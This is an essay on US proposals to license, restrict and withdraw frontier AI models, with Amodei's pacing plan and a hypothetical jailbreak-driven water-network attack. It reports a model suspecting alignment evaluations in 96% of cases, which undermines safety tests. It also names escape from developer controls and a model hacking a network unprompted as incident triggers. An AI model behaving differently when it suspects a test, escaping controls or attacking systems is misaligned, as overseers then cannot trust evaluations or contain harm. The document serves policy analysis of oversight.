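In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block the release of an advanced model it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold. The power to block a release would not be enough if a model turned out to be dangerous three months after it was released.

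The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its explicit expiry term applies to the federal override of state laws, not to the developers. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The states would then regain their powers by default, which would give Congress a reason to review the arrangement or to extend it, as it did with the ban on spaceflight rules.

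Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a stronger measure in September, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The ban would need no exit terms because it would allow no trial.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, responds to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell by arguing that a federal law should replace state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The argument is stronger for suspensions than for reporting requirements. A developer can send three states three different reports, but if it can't tell which state a user is in, one state's suspension could shut the model down nationwide.

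### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes most of the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
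2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check safety practices inside the companies, as examiners do in banks.
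4. **A speed limit.** A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency could stop a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Parekh calls the combination of testing and pacing "something close to a license to train." Such a license would apply earlier in development than the licenses for cars and drugs. California doesn't decide whether Waymo may build a car, and the FDA doesn't generally decide whether a chemist may make a new molecule.

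Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations separate today's models from dangerous ones, so the waits would total 84 days.

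Even that probably overstates the delay. The research organization METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Losing all that help for 14 days would halve the company's progress and set it back about seven days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back 30 to 45. Older models can keep helping, so the actual delay would be shorter, unless the new model was far better at research. Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

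These figures also weaken the objection that a wait would sacrifice large benefits, since the public could use the new model throughout. The main weakness of a waiting period is that the developer can go ahead when it ends unless someone has found a danger and has the power to act on it. The wait protects people only if testers use the time and an authority can extend it.

### Who benefits from the rules

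According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that it would bend regulation to serve the companies being regulated. Karpf, who wants more regulation, objected to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) because Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it proposed to set. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

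The objection that regulation favors established companies is partly right about rules on entry. A company with one approved model already knows the regulator and has paid for a compliance department, while a newcomer has to build one. If the agency used Anthropic's own safeguards as its standard, Anthropic would pass easily and its rivals might not. Exit terms have nearly the opposite effect, because only a company that is already selling a frontier model can lose its approval. The agency could reduce the remaining risk of favoritism by writing its own standards and publishing its reasons.

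In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also proposes that states stay free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, agrees on both points. Unlike the CFPB's exemptions, an approval under such a law would not protect companies from liability.

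### Where the comparison with drugs and cars fails

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Each part strengthens the other, because a company that can't sell without good results has a reason to follow the testing rules. A drug company also needs approval for its future drugs, which gives it a reason to behave well with the current one.

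The system works for drugs partly because the regulator knows what it is approving. Every pill contains the same molecule, so doctors' reports from thousands of patients are about the same drug. People can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so evidence about the original may not apply to the modified version. An unsuccessful drug is also fairly harmless on a shelf, while someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

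Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will occur. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do this for frontier AI. Testers look for the dangers they can imagine. Regulators did the same before the 2008 crisis, when they ran stress tests on financial firms but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices.

Driverless cars are a poor comparison for a different reason. Crashes per mile is a meaningful measure because most miles are alike, and drivers don't learn how to cause a crash from one in another city. But a criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards can use the method many times and publish it. One successful attack may therefore predict many more, and the statistical tests for driverless cars, which treat events as independent, would detect the danger too slowly.

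A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which no drug can do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of its safety tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 clearly show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 40 passes can rule out only a failure rate above about 7%.

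An agency can't assume that the other 960 results are informative, although they may be, because a model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently. Evidence from real use therefore matters more for AI than for most products, which is an argument for a provisional approval with close monitoring. Testers can also examine a model's internal workings, although Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers have mostly done this on small models.

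### Can an agency do the work?

Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments (31%) five years later. They also point out that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while frontier AI developers face far less oversight. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors seriously considering an approval system, but recommends that governments make several preparations before applying one to frontier models.

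The agency's weak expertise is a reason to choose rules that require less of it. If an approval lapses unless the developer supplies evidence, officials don't have to prove a danger. They also don't have to decide anything on the first day after a listed event if the restriction is automatic. Embedded evaluators would also help if the agency paid them and could replace them.

A government that can't yet judge a model before release could begin with the power to restrict and withdraw it afterward, and add review before release later. US drug regulation developed in this order. Congress let the federal government inspect drugs on the market and remove them in 1906, but didn't add review before sale until the 1930s.

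### A set of exit terms

The terms in the table are a synthesis of the earlier cases, not a published proposal. They depend on a law against offering a frontier model without approval, because a company can give up a permission it doesn't need, as Upstart did when it wanted to change its model. They also depend on the developer not publishing the weights, since nobody can recall them after publication.

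| Term | Proposed rule | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Certain events restrict the model automatically: serious harm, a defeated safeguard, an escape from the developer's controls, or an error rate above a set limit | Utah's pause for Nolla covers sudden events but not gradual decline |
| Decision-maker | An agency can restrict or suspend at once, but must name the fault and offer a hearing within 21 days | By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 order named no fault it could correct |
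| Duty to disclose | The developer reports within 24 hours and hands over full records; withholding them is a separate ground for revocation | Cruise did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Interim restriction | Before approval, the developer shows that it can cut off particular users, functions and channels | An order about foreign users became a full shutdown of Fable 5 |
| Default at expiry | The approval lapses after 12 months, with one three-month extension if the agency is late | British ministers extended the e-scooter trials five times |
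| Re-review after changes | The agency reviews new capabilities, new tools and changes to safeguards, without restarting the 12 months | California restarts a driverless testing permit's term when it approves a change to the test's limits |
| Wind-down | Critical services keep a tested fallback, and may get extra time if the model isn't endangering their own users | The FDA refused extra time for Makena, which had no proven benefit |
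| Reinstatement | Independent testers check the repair, access returns in stages, and the agency answers within 30 days | Waymo judged its own freeway repair, and the problem came back |

The trigger for an automatic restriction is hard to write because a popular model will be involved in some serious harm almost every month. If it has 100 million users and one in ten million suffers serious harm connected with it each month, the agency will receive ten reports a month. Some of those people would have been hurt anyway. The restriction should therefore apply only if the model made a material difference, and should switch off only the function involved. The agency can then decide whether to go further.

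The agency could promise not to fine developers for incidents they report on time, while keeping the power to restrict the model. This would give developers less reason to conceal incidents. Embedded evaluators would also make concealment riskier, because they might find the incidents themselves.

In the United States, Congress would have to write the lapse into the law explicitly. Otherwise, under section 558(c), a slow agency could turn a 12-month approval into an open-ended one. A single extension protects the developer and its users from an ordinary backlog. If the agency still hasn't decided after three months, the service has to wind down even if the model is safe. The best way to reduce that risk is to give the agency enough staff.

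The expiry date might matter less than how the agency reviews changes to the model. Anthropic was selling a successor to Fable 5 within about five months, so a developer could replace a model twice before its first approval ran out. If every update had to wait for full approval, developers would delay repairs as well as improvements. The agency could instead let developers make minor changes after notifying it, as long as they kept the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI had the previous version ready when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

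### Rival countries

Strict terms in one country could drive developers or customers to another. Carpenter and Ezell consider this a more serious problem for AI than for drugs, because the harm can spread across borders, and they conclude that approval in a single country would have limited effect without international coordination. Amodei would address this by slowing China with export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety.

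An approval requirement would also apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the country, so a developer that moved abroad would escape the rules on training but still need approval to serve domestic customers. The requirement wouldn't help with models that people can download or models that a foreign government builds for its own use.

The objection also applies less to exit terms than to a long review before release. A developer that never has a serious incident loses little time to exit terms, apart from the reviews of its changes. Other countries also don't always compete by relaxing their rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation and later became more like it.

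### A serious incident on day 120

In a hypothetical example, an agency approves a model for 12 months. On day 120, criminals use a new jailbreak to make the model break into a water company's network, and 40,000 homes lose water for a day.

- **Day 120.** The developer's monitor detects the attack. A safeguard has failed, so the developer must switch off the model's ability to operate other computers, except for vetted customers.
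- **Day 121.** The developer reports the attack and hands over its records.
- **Day 123.** The agency keeps the restriction in place and lets the rest of the service continue.
- **Day 130.** Attackers get around the restriction by asking the model for instructions and carrying them out themselves. The agency suspends public access. Hospitals and utilities with vetted accounts keep the model while they move to their fallbacks.
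- **Day 151.** The agency must hold a hearing by this date if the developer asked for one on day 130.
- **Day 160.** The developer submits a repair.
- **Day 190.** The agency must answer. It accepts the repair and begins to restore access in stages.
- **Day 305.** The developer must apply by this date if it wants to renew or convert the approval.
- **Day 365.** The approval lapses unless the agency has renewed or converted it.

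The threshold rule explains why the agency restricted the model first and suspended it a week later. Suppose that suspending public access during the investigation would lose 100 units of benefit if the attack was isolated, and avoid 400 units of harm if the jailbreak was general. The restriction would lose only a tenth of that benefit. On day 123, the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that the jailbreak is general, and expects the restriction to prevent 90% of the harm. By day 130, it puts the chance at 50% and has learned that the restriction prevents only half of the harm.

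| Average loss | Continue | Restrict | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 123 | 80 | 16 | 80 |
| Day 130 | 200 | 105 | 50 |

On day 123, the restriction was five times better than a full suspension, which would have been no better than doing nothing, so an agency that could only suspend would have had no good option. On day 130, the suspension was clearly best, and an agency that could only restrict would have been left with a weaker remedy.

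American state laws would not have produced this result. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident, the developer's report would be due on day 123 in New York and on day 135 in California. The attack might not count in California, whose definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Neither state's law provides for a suspension. The European Commission could have asked the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but it has no deadline for making that request.

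Independent testers should retry the original jailbreak before the agency accepts the repair. If the jailbreak succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts before the repair and in none of 300 afterward, its success rate is probably now below 1%. But that result applies only to that jailbreak, and the criminals will look for another. The testers should therefore search for new ones too, and the agency should restore the model's ability to operate other computers only after restoring everything else.

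The agency also has to decide whether the developer may keep using the model internally during the suspension. In this case outsiders caused the harm, so internal use can continue. If the model had broken into the network without being told to while working for one of the developer's employees, the agency should stop internal use as well, including for research on the next model. To do so, the agency would need a power like the one Amodei proposes over training runs.

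The 12 months keep running during the suspension, but the agency adds the lost days back if the hearing finds that the suspension was unjustified. Otherwise, the developer has 175 days of use after the repair to support its application. If the developer is already selling a successor by then, the successor needs its own approval. Evidence from the old model should count only to the extent that tests show the same safeguards work on the new one.

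The agency could respond in steps because the first attack was limited and people could recover from it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators may not be able to learn gradually about the most severe risks, because the damage could be hard to escape once it happened. For a model that could help someone create a pandemic, H might be 10,000 times B, so the agency should refuse approval if it saw more than about a 0.01% chance of that outcome. Current tests can't establish a probability that low. Because the automatic trigger would apply only after the first incident, the agency would have to require the developer to remove the ability or restrict it to vetted users before release.
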